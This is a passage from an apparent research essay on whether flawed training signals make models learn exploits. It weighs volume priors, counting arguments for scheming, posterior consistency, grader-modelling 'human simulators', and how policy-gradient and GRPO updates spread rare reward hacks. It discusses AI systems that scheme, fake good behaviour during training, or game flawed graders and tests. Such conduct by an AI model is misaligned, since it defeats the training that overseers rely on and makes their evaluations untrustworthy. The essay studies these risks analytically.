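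They estimate that a random draw would land in this region about once in 10^360,000,000 tries.

Multiplying the exponent by ln 10, which is 2.303, turns this into about 8.3 × 10^8 nats. The Pythia models trained on approximately 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) records, and predicting each token is one training example. The cost comes to

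$$\frac{8.3\times10^{8}\ \text{nats}}{3.0\times10^{11}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.0028\ \text{nats per token}.$$

A solution that started 360 million orders of magnitude behind a rival would therefore catch up if it gave the correct token, on average, a probability 0.3% higher than the rival did. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens loses 10.8 nats on each one, and even a small trained model saves several of those. That saving is more than a thousand times the improvement needed to offset the difference in volume. The existence of Pythia 31M is therefore evidence against the claim that tiny volume alone rules a solution out.

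Defenders of the view never claimed that training can't find small regions, so this is not a fair test of it. The competition between an exploit and the intended solution depends on the difference between their log volumes, which can't be read from the figure for one trained model. Both solutions need the same grammar, the same vocabulary and most of the same facts, and whatever they share cancels out of that difference. An exploit that takes 1,000 extra bits has a log-volume deficit of 693 nats, less than a millionth of the total for Pythia 31M.

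Nor could anyone get the difference by running the method on two models and subtracting. An error of 0.001% in a total of 8.3 × 10^8 nats is 8,300 nats, twelve times the deficit in question. The estimates are also lower bounds on the volume, and the gap between two lower bounds could be larger or smaller than the true gap. There is some reason to think the bound is loose. It works out at 39 bits per parameter, although a computer normally stores a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so the saved model is itself a shorter description. (The starting distribution may also just be a poor code for trained weights.)

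The experiment in the same paper that comes closest to comparing two solutions uses "poisoned" networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, adding a term to one copy's loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both copies did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended up with the smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning, and it dropped below the clean copy only after about 30,000 steps. The final result matches the view's prediction, since a network that does the task and also misbehaves elsewhere should need more machinery than one that only does the task.

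### The dispute over counting arguments

Results like these play a part in a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. According to one argument for expecting scheming, the counting argument, far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for its own sake, because behaving well in training is useful for almost any long-term aim. Both kinds of system score highly in training, so without further information we should expect a schemer.

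Critics answer that far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so the same reasoning implies that networks should nearly always fail on new data, which they usually don't. In the Boolean experiments, 2^64 functions matched all 64 training labels. A learner that chose among them with equal probability did no better than chance on the other inputs, while a network with a strong preference for simplicity did well on simple targets. The critics conclude that counting the possible outcomes of one kind doesn't show how likely training is to produce them.

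Defenders of the counting argument reply that it was always about parameters, and that the parallel argument's premise is false when counted that way. Suppose a program has 10,000 bits, and the computer ignores everything after the part it needs. A rule that takes 100 bits then has 2^9,900 versions, one for every way of filling the unused space. A memorised list that takes 1,000 bits has only 2^9,000. There are many more possible lists than rules, but each rule has 2^900 times as many versions as each list. Counting versions therefore favours simplicity and correctly predicts that networks will often generalise. Someone can accept that prediction and still expect schemers.

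I don't think the reply rescues the original argument, but it does change what the argument's defenders have to show. Counting goals is no longer enough. They have to show that the parameter settings that implement scheming have more total volume than those that implement good behaviour, and nobody has measured either volume. The critics' case is also incomplete, because simplicity bias is evidence against scheming only if scheming is complex for a network, and the experiments on Boolean functions and digits can't establish whether it is.

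Both sides of the dispute also assume that schemers and well-behaved systems score equally well in training, so they are arguing only about which one the prior favors. They leave out that a flawed training signal is dangerous because it can score an exploit higher than good behavior.

### When the exploit fits better

Nearly all the evidence for this view has the same limitation. Mingard and colleagues use the all-or-nothing likelihood in both papers, and in the digit experiments they discarded any run that failed to reach a perfect score. The prior therefore could not have made training accept a worse fit in these papers.

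Training found complicated functions when perfect fit required them. Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels on 1,000 handwritten digits and trained networks until they matched every label, including the corrupted ones. Similarly, the poisoned classifier's solution had less volume than the clean one, but training still produced it because the added term in the loss rewarded it.

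Scherlis and Belrose build the restriction into their own hypothesis. For two regions of parameter space, A and B, they split the odds that training ends in one rather than the other:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\ln\frac{V_A}{V_B}+\ln\frac{d_A}{d_B}.$$

V is a region's prior volume, and d is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density within it. Before training, d is 1 for both regions, so only volume counts. The hypothesis is that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training. It applies only when both regions have a low training loss, because if the losses differ significantly, a good optimiser will eventually make the density term very large. A flawed signal can produce such a difference in loss.

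The best reply is that the prior does sometimes outweigh a better fit while data are scarce, as it did in one experiment. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained image networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also carried a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks helped to predict the label, and in one set of experiments a solution that used them would have fitted better than one that relied on the digit's shape alone, but using them required memorising the whole bank. Relying on shape corresponds to the intended solution here, and using the watermarks corresponds to the exploit.

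They expected a network to choose as minimum message length does, and so to switch to the watermarks at the break-even point. With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Larger banks of patterns delayed the switch. Across all configurations, including others in which the misleading feature was the simpler one, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The change was more gradual than the formula implies, because networks near the switching point used both features.

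This is much better evidence for the view than any number of ties in fit. Training produced a simpler solution even though another fit better, because the better-fitting one was too complex for the amount of data. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could deliberately be used to keep a model on the simpler, more robust solution. A similar effect may explain why models in some runs never learned an available hack, although there are other possible explanations. However, the protection lasts only up to the break-even point, and the same experiment shows that it fails beyond it.

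The experiment also did not measure prior volume. To find the description length of a solution, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss before the networks learned to use it. A "complex" feature is therefore one that this kind of network needs many examples to learn. It is not very surprising that such a feature also takes over late when others are present, though the close match in timing is still informative.

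All of these networks started from random parameters, but the models that human graders score have usually been trained on a lot of human writing first. Marty and colleagues argue that such pretraining makes complex solutions easier to reach, because the model has already learned much of the structure they need. Their argument is about robust solutions, but the same reasoning applies to exploits, as in Christiano's example of a model that reuses its machinery for predicting people. A model of the grader might take a million bits, but most of them could be in place before the first graded example, and the exploit would then need only the extra bits that put them to use.

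## The case that a strictly better fit wins with enough data

An exploit that takes 1,000 extra bits to specify starts 693 nats behind. This deficit doesn't grow with more data, and the exploit's better fit makes up some of it, on average, with every example. To close the gap, the exploit needs an average advantage of about 0.007 nats per example over 100,000 examples, or less than a millionth of a nat per example over a billion. People who expect the better fit to win therefore don't need to dispute anyone's estimate of the deficit, because enough data will outweigh any finite deficit.

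### What the posterior converges to

Write q for the process that produces the labels, here the hasty grader, and p for the probabilities a solution gives. The solution's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by D(q‖p), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero only when the solution's probabilities match the grader's. If the examples are independent, the law of large numbers brings the average log-likelihood ratio to its expected value:

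$$\frac{1}{n}\ln(\text{posterior odds})\;\longrightarrow\; D(q\,\|\,p_I)-D(q\,\|\,p_E).$$

The prior odds contribute ln(V_E/V_I)/n to the left-hand side, and this contribution goes to zero as n grows. For an exploit that models the grader completely, the last term is zero. The limit is then the intended solution's divergence from the grader. If that divergence is above zero, the odds in favour of the exploit grow exponentially with n.

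Statisticians call this *posterior consistency*. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the solution that matches the process behind the data, provided the prior gave that solution some weight. They usually find this reassuring, because two researchers with very different priors will end up agreeing as long as neither has ruled that solution out. But in the chair example, the process behind the data is the grader's marking. If a designer collects more marks from the same grader, the posterior puts more and more weight on the solution in which hidden chairs don't count.

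The exploit doesn't have to fit perfectly to win. When no available solution matches the labelling process exactly, the posterior concentrates on the closest one. Suppose the grader misses chairs behind tables and behind curtains. A model that leaves out only the chairs behind tables still matches his labels more closely than a model that counts every chair.

### Copying the human's mistakes

Christiano and colleagues apply this reasoning to their two ways of answering questions about the diamond. The human simulator can reach a lower loss than the honest direct translator because it can copy any systematic error in the human's answers. They note that some people regard this as the main obstacle to training a model to answer honestly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued that the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always include a model of that person.

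Christiano and colleagues are less worried about labelling errors. They think the prior is the more basic problem, because the human simulator could win even with perfect labels. They also expect that a training procedure whose prior favoured honest answers would tolerate some errors, and they call the tolerable amount the "margin of error". If a learner needs only 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, since the dataset would then probably contain no errors. If it needs a billion examples, the same standard requires an error rate of about one in a billion, which they think labellers could achieve with enough care.

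The break-even calculation tolerates more flawed labels when the exploit is more complex. One flawed label in a billion improves the exploit's relative fit by about 22 nats, enough to offset a prior deficit of 31 bits. An exploit with 1,000 extra bits would need about 38 flawed labels in the billion. The argument therefore doesn't require error-free labels, but 38 errors in a billion is still a far lower rate than that of any grader described earlier.

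Several of the proposed remedies reduce the exploit's fit advantage instead of relying on the prior. The designers could give an answer a loss of 1 only when a human finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative, and 0 otherwise. The exploit then gains an advantage only where the human is confident and wrong. A second model could reduce the number of these cases by learning to point out ways the human might be mistaken.

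Another proposal is to look for the flawed labels afterwards. If a few examples decide between the human simulator and the direct translator, they should have an unusually large influence on how the model answers questions where the two disagree. The designers could estimate that influence from the gradients, then relabel the examples or remove them. This is a good idea when flawed labels are rare and someone can recognise them. At a flaw rate of 1%, a million photographs include 10,000 that need rechecking, and a second grader who also doesn't look behind tables will repeat the first one's mistakes.

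### When the training signal is a reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does, and suppose that training strengthens a pattern to the extent that its behaviour earns reward. In their example, a coding system's reward is the number of tests it passes, some of which are erroneous, plus a score from another model. A system that only wants its code to pass the correct tests earns a high reward, but it would earn more if it also passed the erroneous tests and catered to the scoring model's preferences.

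They conclude that intended motivations are "generally not maximally fit" when the reward is flawed. They list three kinds of motivation that can be maximally fit: seeking reward itself or something closely tied to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

They don't predict that the fittest motivation will win. In their analogy with Bayesian inference, predictions should be "sampled from the posterior" instead of simply picking the option that gained most from the update. The starting weights still matter, and they expect training to stop well short of optimal behaviour. Current models often finish training without learning hacks that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them.

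Sampling from the posterior gives less protection than it might seem to, because the posterior switches abruptly around the break-even point, and soon afterwards almost every sample is the exploit. The advice makes a large difference if training ends near or before the break-even point, or if training doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Mallen and Shlegeris call the comparison with Bayes a "rough analogy".

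### Costs that recur

The argument so far assumes that the exploit's complexity counts against it only once. To test this, it helps to separate two ways simplicity can matter, which Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training. Simplicity can contribute to reward, since a system with a simpler goal might store it in fewer parameters and use the spare ones to score higher. It can also be an extra criterion that training favours on top of reward. If only contributions to reward matter, we should expect the highest-scoring solution, apart from noise and slack in training, but extra criteria can let a lower-scoring solution win.

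Carlsmith compares the second case to predicting which house someone will buy when they are trying very hard to find the cheapest one but also have other, poorly understood tastes, and he would base that prediction on price.

Whether that is good advice depends on how the extra criterion grows. A prior volume enters the log odds once, so it washes out. A cost of c nats on every example does not:

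$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\ln\frac{V_E}{V_I}+n\,(L_I-L_E-c).$$

If the exploit's per-example penalty c is larger than its fit advantage, more data makes the exploit less likely. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, the fit advantage is 0.0079 nats per example, so a penalty of 0.01 nats per example would stop training from preferring the exploit, however large the dataset. A penalty on large weights can have this effect if engineers add it to the average loss with a fixed coefficient. Its influence relative to fit then stays constant as the dataset grows, while that of a Bayesian prior shrinks.

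Time spent reasoning is another candidate. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out repeatedly that behaving well serves its long-term goal, and has to watch for chances to defect. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage in simplicity, and suggests that designers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. The same would apply to an exploit that requires consulting a model of the grader before each answer, but not to one that saves time, such as writing a single word that the grader always rewards.

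Mallen and Shlegeris also separate influences that wash out from those that persist. They say that the habits a model acquires in pretraining, before reinforcement learning, wash out, while a schemer's tendency to turn into a plain reward-seeker persists. Training only ever requires the schemer to get reward, so its other drives may waste away. This pressure lasts as long as training does, so it isn't a prior in the sense of a starting weight.

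The arithmetic that lets a flawed training signal overcome a good prior could also let a good signal overcome a very bad one. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemers for every system that behaves well for its own sake. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining candidates, overcoming those odds takes only about 100 steps, in a training run that may have a million. He made up the ratio, however, and a step helps only if it favours one kind of system over the other.

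### A transformer that changes its solution

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed a network moving from a simple solution to a more complex one that fits better. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs, and each pair consisted of a list of eight numbers and a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights, which they call a task, stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the network had to predict each sum from the pairs before it. Each run drew its tasks from a fixed pool of between one and 32,768 tasks, except for one run that drew a new task for every sequence.

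There are two good ways to make these predictions. *Ridge regression* estimates the weights from the pairs seen so far and works for any task. The other method memorises the pool of tasks and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. This gives the lowest possible error on the training data but does worse on tasks from outside the pool. Here ridge regression represents the intended solution and memorising the pool represents the exploit. All the labels are correct, so the limited pool represents the flaw.

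The network was a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. With very small pools of tasks, it went almost straight to memorising. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then specialised in the pool, so its error on new tasks fell and later rose. The turning point came at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. With 182 or 256 tasks, the network ended up between ridge regression and memorising, and with 362 or more it settled on ridge regression.

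The free-energy formula predicts this pattern if the memorising solution becomes more complex as the pool grows while its advantage in fit shrinks. Carroll and colleagues checked both conditions and found that the gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank. To measure complexity, they estimated the learning coefficient of each fully trained network from how much its loss rose, on average, when they moved to nearby parameters. For networks that had memorised the pool, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the pool size where the temporary stage began to appear. Below that size, memorising was both simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression had no advantage at any stage.

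The evidence on complexity is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. The complexity estimate unexpectedly levelled off beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks only approximated the ideal memorising predictor. For the largest task pools, nobody could measure the memorising solution's complexity because no network adopted it.

### Why the larger pools never switched

The Bayesian account implies that networks should eventually memorise any finite pool of tasks, since memorising it always gives a strictly better fit. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switched to memorising. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations and don't settle on one.

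The network might be unable to represent the better solution, in which case posterior consistency gives no reason to expect that solution to win. Smaller networks did stop switching at slightly smaller pools. But 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, which a network with 2.65 million parameters should be able to store easily, though comparing all the tasks within two layers might be difficult. A large language model that already predicts people well is much better equipped to represent one grader's habits.

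Another possibility is that training stopped too early. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, provide some evidence for this. They studied the same kind of switch in three settings, including linear regression. In another, each sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the contents of the urns, or ignore them and count the colours drawn so far. Even with many urns, the networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising.

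They fitted a formula for the log odds of memorising over the general solution:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in average loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general solutions, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' predictions. With only these three constants across 11 training runs, the formula matched the networks' predictions very closely, including in conditions not used for the fit. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in predictions.

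The complexity cost is still a one-off payment in this formula, as the argument requires. But the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps, because α is above zero. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover time

$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were one half, doubling the complexity cost would quadruple the training needed, whereas under ordinary Bayesian inference it would only double it. The crossover time goes to infinity as ΔL approaches zero, so a better-fitting solution can be certain to win eventually but not within any training run that someone will pay for.

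Wider networks also had a smaller fitted β, which means a lighter penalty on complexity, and they memorised more. If this carries over to exploits, larger models will reach the break-even point sooner, but that is a reasonable guess at best because the experiments used small networks and only two competing solutions. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that their network may have lost its ability to change, because many weights in similar networks collapse towards zero late in training. In that case, more training on the same data might never have produced the switch.

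### Patching the intended solution

One objection is that a network could count the chairs and add a few local exceptions for the cases the grader gets wrong, without learning a complete model of the grader. Mallen and Shlegeris raise this possibility, suggesting that a less influential patchwork of unintended drives could "fill in the suboptimal cracks" in an intended motivation. A complete model of the grader would then have a much smaller advantage in fit.

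Listing the flawed examples one by one saves no bits, as the break-even calculation showed, so a patch has to be a rule that covers a whole kind of case, such as chairs behind tables or chairs visible only in a mirror. Suppose each patch takes 50 bits and a general model of what a hurried person notices takes 1,000. Suppose also that the flaw rate is 1% and that ten equally common kinds of case account for all the errors. Ten patches take 500 bits, so the patched solution overtakes the intended one after about 6,200 examples. The general exploit would need about 12,400 examples to overtake the intended solution, and it never overtakes the patched one, because it takes more bits and fits no better.

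With 40 kinds of case instead of ten, the patches take 2,000 bits, at 50 bits each. The general exploit then fits the same labels in fewer bits, so it wins first. The changeover comes at 20 kinds.

Patches can also delay the general exploit without excluding it. Suppose that, besides the ten common kinds, there are many rare ones that together cause errors on another 0.01% of the photographs. The general exploit predicts these errors too, and they are its only advantage over the patched solution. With an advantage of 0.001 nats per example, it needs about 340,000 examples to make up for being 500 bits more complex. The objection is right that patching shrinks the fit advantage, in this case by a factor of more than 50.

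It does much less to protect the intended solution. The patched model reproduces about 99% of the grader's errors, and it beats the honest chair-counter sooner than the general exploit would have. The designers do gain better behaviour in new situations. For example, the patched model counts a chair behind a piano, which no patch covers, while the general exploit leaves it out. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a real model with a similar split, which aimed to cheat the reward in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation.

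They doubt that a heavily patched solution would survive varied training. Each new environment needs a new patch, and until the model has one, it scores worse than a model that works out what the grader rewards. Training therefore keeps strengthening the general strategy. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this idea mathematically. On each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how it will be graded or uses a skill specific to that task, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about the grader starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments eventually makes it dominant.

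In that model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reasoning about the grader multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. Under Bayes' rule the requirement grows much more slowly, since a tenfold drop in prior volume adds only 2.3 nats to the deficit. The model makes strong assumptions, including that improving a task-specific skill never helps the system that reasons about the grader. Its author proposes experiments to check whether real training behaves like the model.

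How much better a general exploit fits depends largely on how many kinds of flaw the training signal has. Mallen and Shlegeris think developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a model with one unintended drive for each could earn nearly the maximum reward. Such a model could keep those separate drives indefinitely. The general exploit would have a much larger advantage if training used thousands of separately written graders, each with its own mistakes.

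## The case that what training can reach decides

The two previous views disagree about how volume and fit trade off in the posterior. According to the third view, the posterior may be the wrong thing to calculate, because a solution that training never comes near won't appear in the trained model, no matter how much volume it has or how well it fits.

### Why gradient descent may not sample the posterior

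With the right noise added to each step, gradient descent eventually samples from the posterior. This procedure is called *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, and its *mixing time* is the number of steps before the position of the parameters no longer depends on where they started. Scherlis and Belrose consider these mixing times "unrealistically long" for neural networks, and they think the strict Bayesian claim is probably false for ordinary training.

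A simple example shows why mixing can take so long. Suppose an exploit has a millionth of the intended solution's prior volume and a fit advantage of 0.01 nats per example, so it breaks even after about 1,380 examples. Suppose also that every path between the two solutions crosses a ridge where the average loss is 0.01 nats higher than at the intended solution. With 10,000 examples, the posterior odds favour the exploit by about 10^37 to one. But the total loss on the ridge is now 100 nats higher, so a sampler at T = 1 visits a patch of the ridge about 10^43 times less often than an equally large patch at the intended solution. The data that make the exploit overwhelmingly probable also put it practically out of reach. (A network with millions of parameters may offer a way round the ridge, and ordinary training has its own effective temperature, so real crossings could be much easier.)

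Gradient descent with small steps and no noise can't cross a ridge, so each starting point leads into one valley. If one start in a thousand leads to the exploit, one run in a thousand ends there, whether the exploit's fit advantage is 0.01 nats or 1 nat per example. For a Bayesian learner with prior odds of one in a thousand, the exploit would reach even odds after 691 examples with the smaller advantage and after seven with the larger.

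Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker hypothesis along these lines. They propose that the chance of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of that region's *basin*, meaning all the parameter settings from which training flows towards it. Prior volume as defined earlier counts only the settings that already implement a solution. An exploit that almost no random network implements could still have a large basin, if many networks move towards it during training. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the quantity the third view depends on.

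They limit the hypothesis to competition between basins because it fails inside a single basin. Their example is a bowl-shaped loss with different curvatures in different directions. Suppose two parameters have curvatures 1 and 10, and both start at values drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Gradient descent shrinks a parameter with curvature h by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t, so its variance across many runs falls to e^(−2ht). At t = 1 the two variances are 0.14 and 0.000000002, a ratio of 66 million. Under the posterior, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/h when data are plentiful, so the ratio should be about 10. Noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually correct the ratio, but the noise in real training is stronger in the steeper directions.

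The choice of optimiser may matter as well. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from the larger share of parameter space the architecture gives them. If so, changing only the optimiser could change how strongly training favours an intended solution over an exploit.

### Counting the networks that fit

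Pakman and colleagues measured how far gradient descent departs from random sampling in networks small enough to compare the two. Two earlier experiments had conflicting results. One of them, by Peleg and Hein, used at most 32 training examples because random guessing becomes too slow with more. If a guess at the weights fits the data with probability p, finding a fit takes 1/p guesses on average, and each additional training example makes p smaller.

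Pakman and colleagues used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, which allows 2^75,958 possible networks. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and updates its estimates as it goes. It tends to reject moves towards combinations it estimates to be common, which pushes it towards rare ones. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the corrections needed to even out the visits show how common each one is. The longest run took 645 hours.

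With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network that fitted them all had a test accuracy of 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. The accuracies were 66.6% and 83.2% with 300 images, and 75.0% and 88.5% with 600, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 17 and then to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, using three architectures, two sets of images, and gradients computed from either all the images or small batches. Between 30 and 300 images the gap shrank in all twelve, but between 300 and 600 it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four.

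Gradient descent therefore looks more like a random sampler when data are plentiful, but the gap at 600 images was still between 5 and 14 points, so the path still made a difference. The gap may also have shrunk because the networks that fitted larger training sets were concentrated in a narrower range of test accuracies, which left less room for any search method to do unusually well or badly. Two methods can therefore reach similar accuracies without choosing the same functions in the same proportions.

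### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

Reach matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the grader scores only the answers the model produces. An exploit earns no reward until the model tries it, whereas a recorded label is there for supervised training whether or not the network would have given it.

Suppose a model can use either an exploit, which earns a reward of 1 from the grader, or the intended solution, which earns 0. Let p be the probability that the model uses the exploit, p0 the value of p under the initial policy, and z = ln(p/(1−p)) the log odds, which training adjusts. Let t be training time, measured as the step size multiplied by the number of updates.

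A plain *policy gradient* method adjusts z in the direction that raises the average reward, which here is p itself. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general rule: the push on each option equals its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. The exploit's reward exceeds the average by 1 − p, so

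$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad t_{1/2}=\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}\approx\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

One factor of p appears because the model rarely samples the exploit, and the other appears because a small probability changes very little when its log odds change.

Many language models train with *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. As Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, an idealised version with very large groups climbs 2 arcsin √p instead of p. When success is rare the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the update:

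$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad t_{1/2}\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{p_0}}.$$

A third kind of update multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its reward times the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this rule for the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. The rule has the form of Bayes' rule, with reward in place of log-likelihood. Under it, the exploit's log odds rise at a constant rate, dz/dt = 1, and its probability reaches one half after a time of about ln(1/p0).

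| Starting probability p0 | Plain policy gradient, about 1/p0 | Divided by standard deviation, about 2/√p0 | Multiplicative, about ln(1/p0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 14 |

Whether an exploit starts at one in ten thousand or one in a million makes little difference to a Bayesian learner, but under the plain policy gradient the rarer exploit takes a hundred times as long to learn. The plain method also gives very little warning. Halfway through the million units, the exploit's probability has only doubled, to two in a million, and it stays below 1% until roughly the last 100 units. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in tasks with many successive decisions, where plain policy gradient methods can take exponentially long or worse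 if the best action starts out too unlikely.

The square-root speed-up depends on what the intended solution earns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, gives honest work an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks honestly, and gives the exploit a reward of 1. If honest work fails on the same 20% of tasks every time, only the exploit can earn a reward on those tasks, and the wait from a starting probability p0 of one in a million becomes 10,000 units instead of 2,000. If honest work instead succeeds at random on 80% of attempts at every task, the standard deviation of the reward stays near 0.4 however rare the exploit is, and the wait is about 2/p0, or two million units.

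### When the exploit never appears

The calculation for GRPO also assumes groups large enough to contain the exploit. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that with M answers per group, and p far below 1/M, dividing by the standard deviation makes the plain method only √(M−1) times faster. For groups of 16, that factor is 3.9, so an exploit that starts at one in a million needs about 258,000 units. Getting close to 2,000 units would require around a million answers per group.

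Other methods put even more weight on rare successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how much weight each method gives a question as the success rate p falls. The weight stays constant in classical reinforcement learning, grows as about 1/√p in GRPO, and grows as 1/p in maximum likelihood. The paper proposes a method that approaches the maximum-likelihood weighting as it uses more samples. Engineers want such methods for problems that a model seldom solves. But a fooled grader marks an exploit as a success, so these methods should also make rare exploits spread faster.

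Training that takes fewer updates can still take as many attempts. Davis and Recht consider a method that samples answers until one succeeds and then trains on it, which does gradient ascent on ln p, as supervised learning does. Starting from a success probability of one in a million, this takes only about 15 units of time. But near the start each update needs about a million attempts, and the total number of attempts again grows as 1/p0. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO's weighting reaches a target success rate in the fewest updates, but that a different weighting is faster when the sampling needed to find rare successes is counted. The multiplicative rule doesn't avoid this problem either, because it can't use the exploit's reward until someone has found out what that reward is.

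All these waiting times are averages, and a real run depends on luck. If the exploit has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it turns up at least once in 100,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

In the other 90.5% of runs the exploit never earns a reward, so nothing reinforces it directly. A run needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance that the exploit appears at least once. So two runs with the same model, grader and settings can end with different behaviour because the exploit happened to appear in only one of them.

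Engineers know this problem as a reason why models fail to learn what they should. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task so hard that every attempt failed. All the answers in each group got the same reward, so none was better than average and the gradient "was zero the whole time". It recommends choosing tasks that the model already solves at least occasionally. Davis and Recht also conclude from their mathematics that no version of policy gradient will make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. The same limit prevents training from reinforcing exploits that the model never produces.

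### When another behaviour takes over first

Training can also favour a more common behaviour over a rare exploit that earns slightly more. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the options started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was already close to the best option after 100 updates. When the best option started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy came to favour the second-best and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the best option is the exploit and the second-best is honest work, a designer who stopped after 1,000 updates would have a model that works honestly.

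When two behaviours both earn the highest reward, policy gradient keeps shifting the odds towards the one that started out more probable, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the odds unchanged. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this result about policy gradient in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, assuming exact gradients and a fixed set of behaviours. Both behaviours have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets a larger update because the model uses it more often. A head start therefore counts for more in this kind of training than the corresponding prior weight would suggest.

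Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a model already has. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to respond about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. This is good evidence that training can select a behaviour without teaching a new skill, but both behaviours started near 50%, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to a behaviour that starts out rare.

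An early penalty can also have a lasting effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that tries a reward hack, gets caught a few times, and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more than honest work. Suppose the penalties reduce the probability of the subtle version from one in a thousand to one in a million. A Bayesian learner would need only 6.9 nats of evidence to undo this, but under the plain policy gradient the wait grows from about a thousand units to a million.

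### Reasoning and longer training

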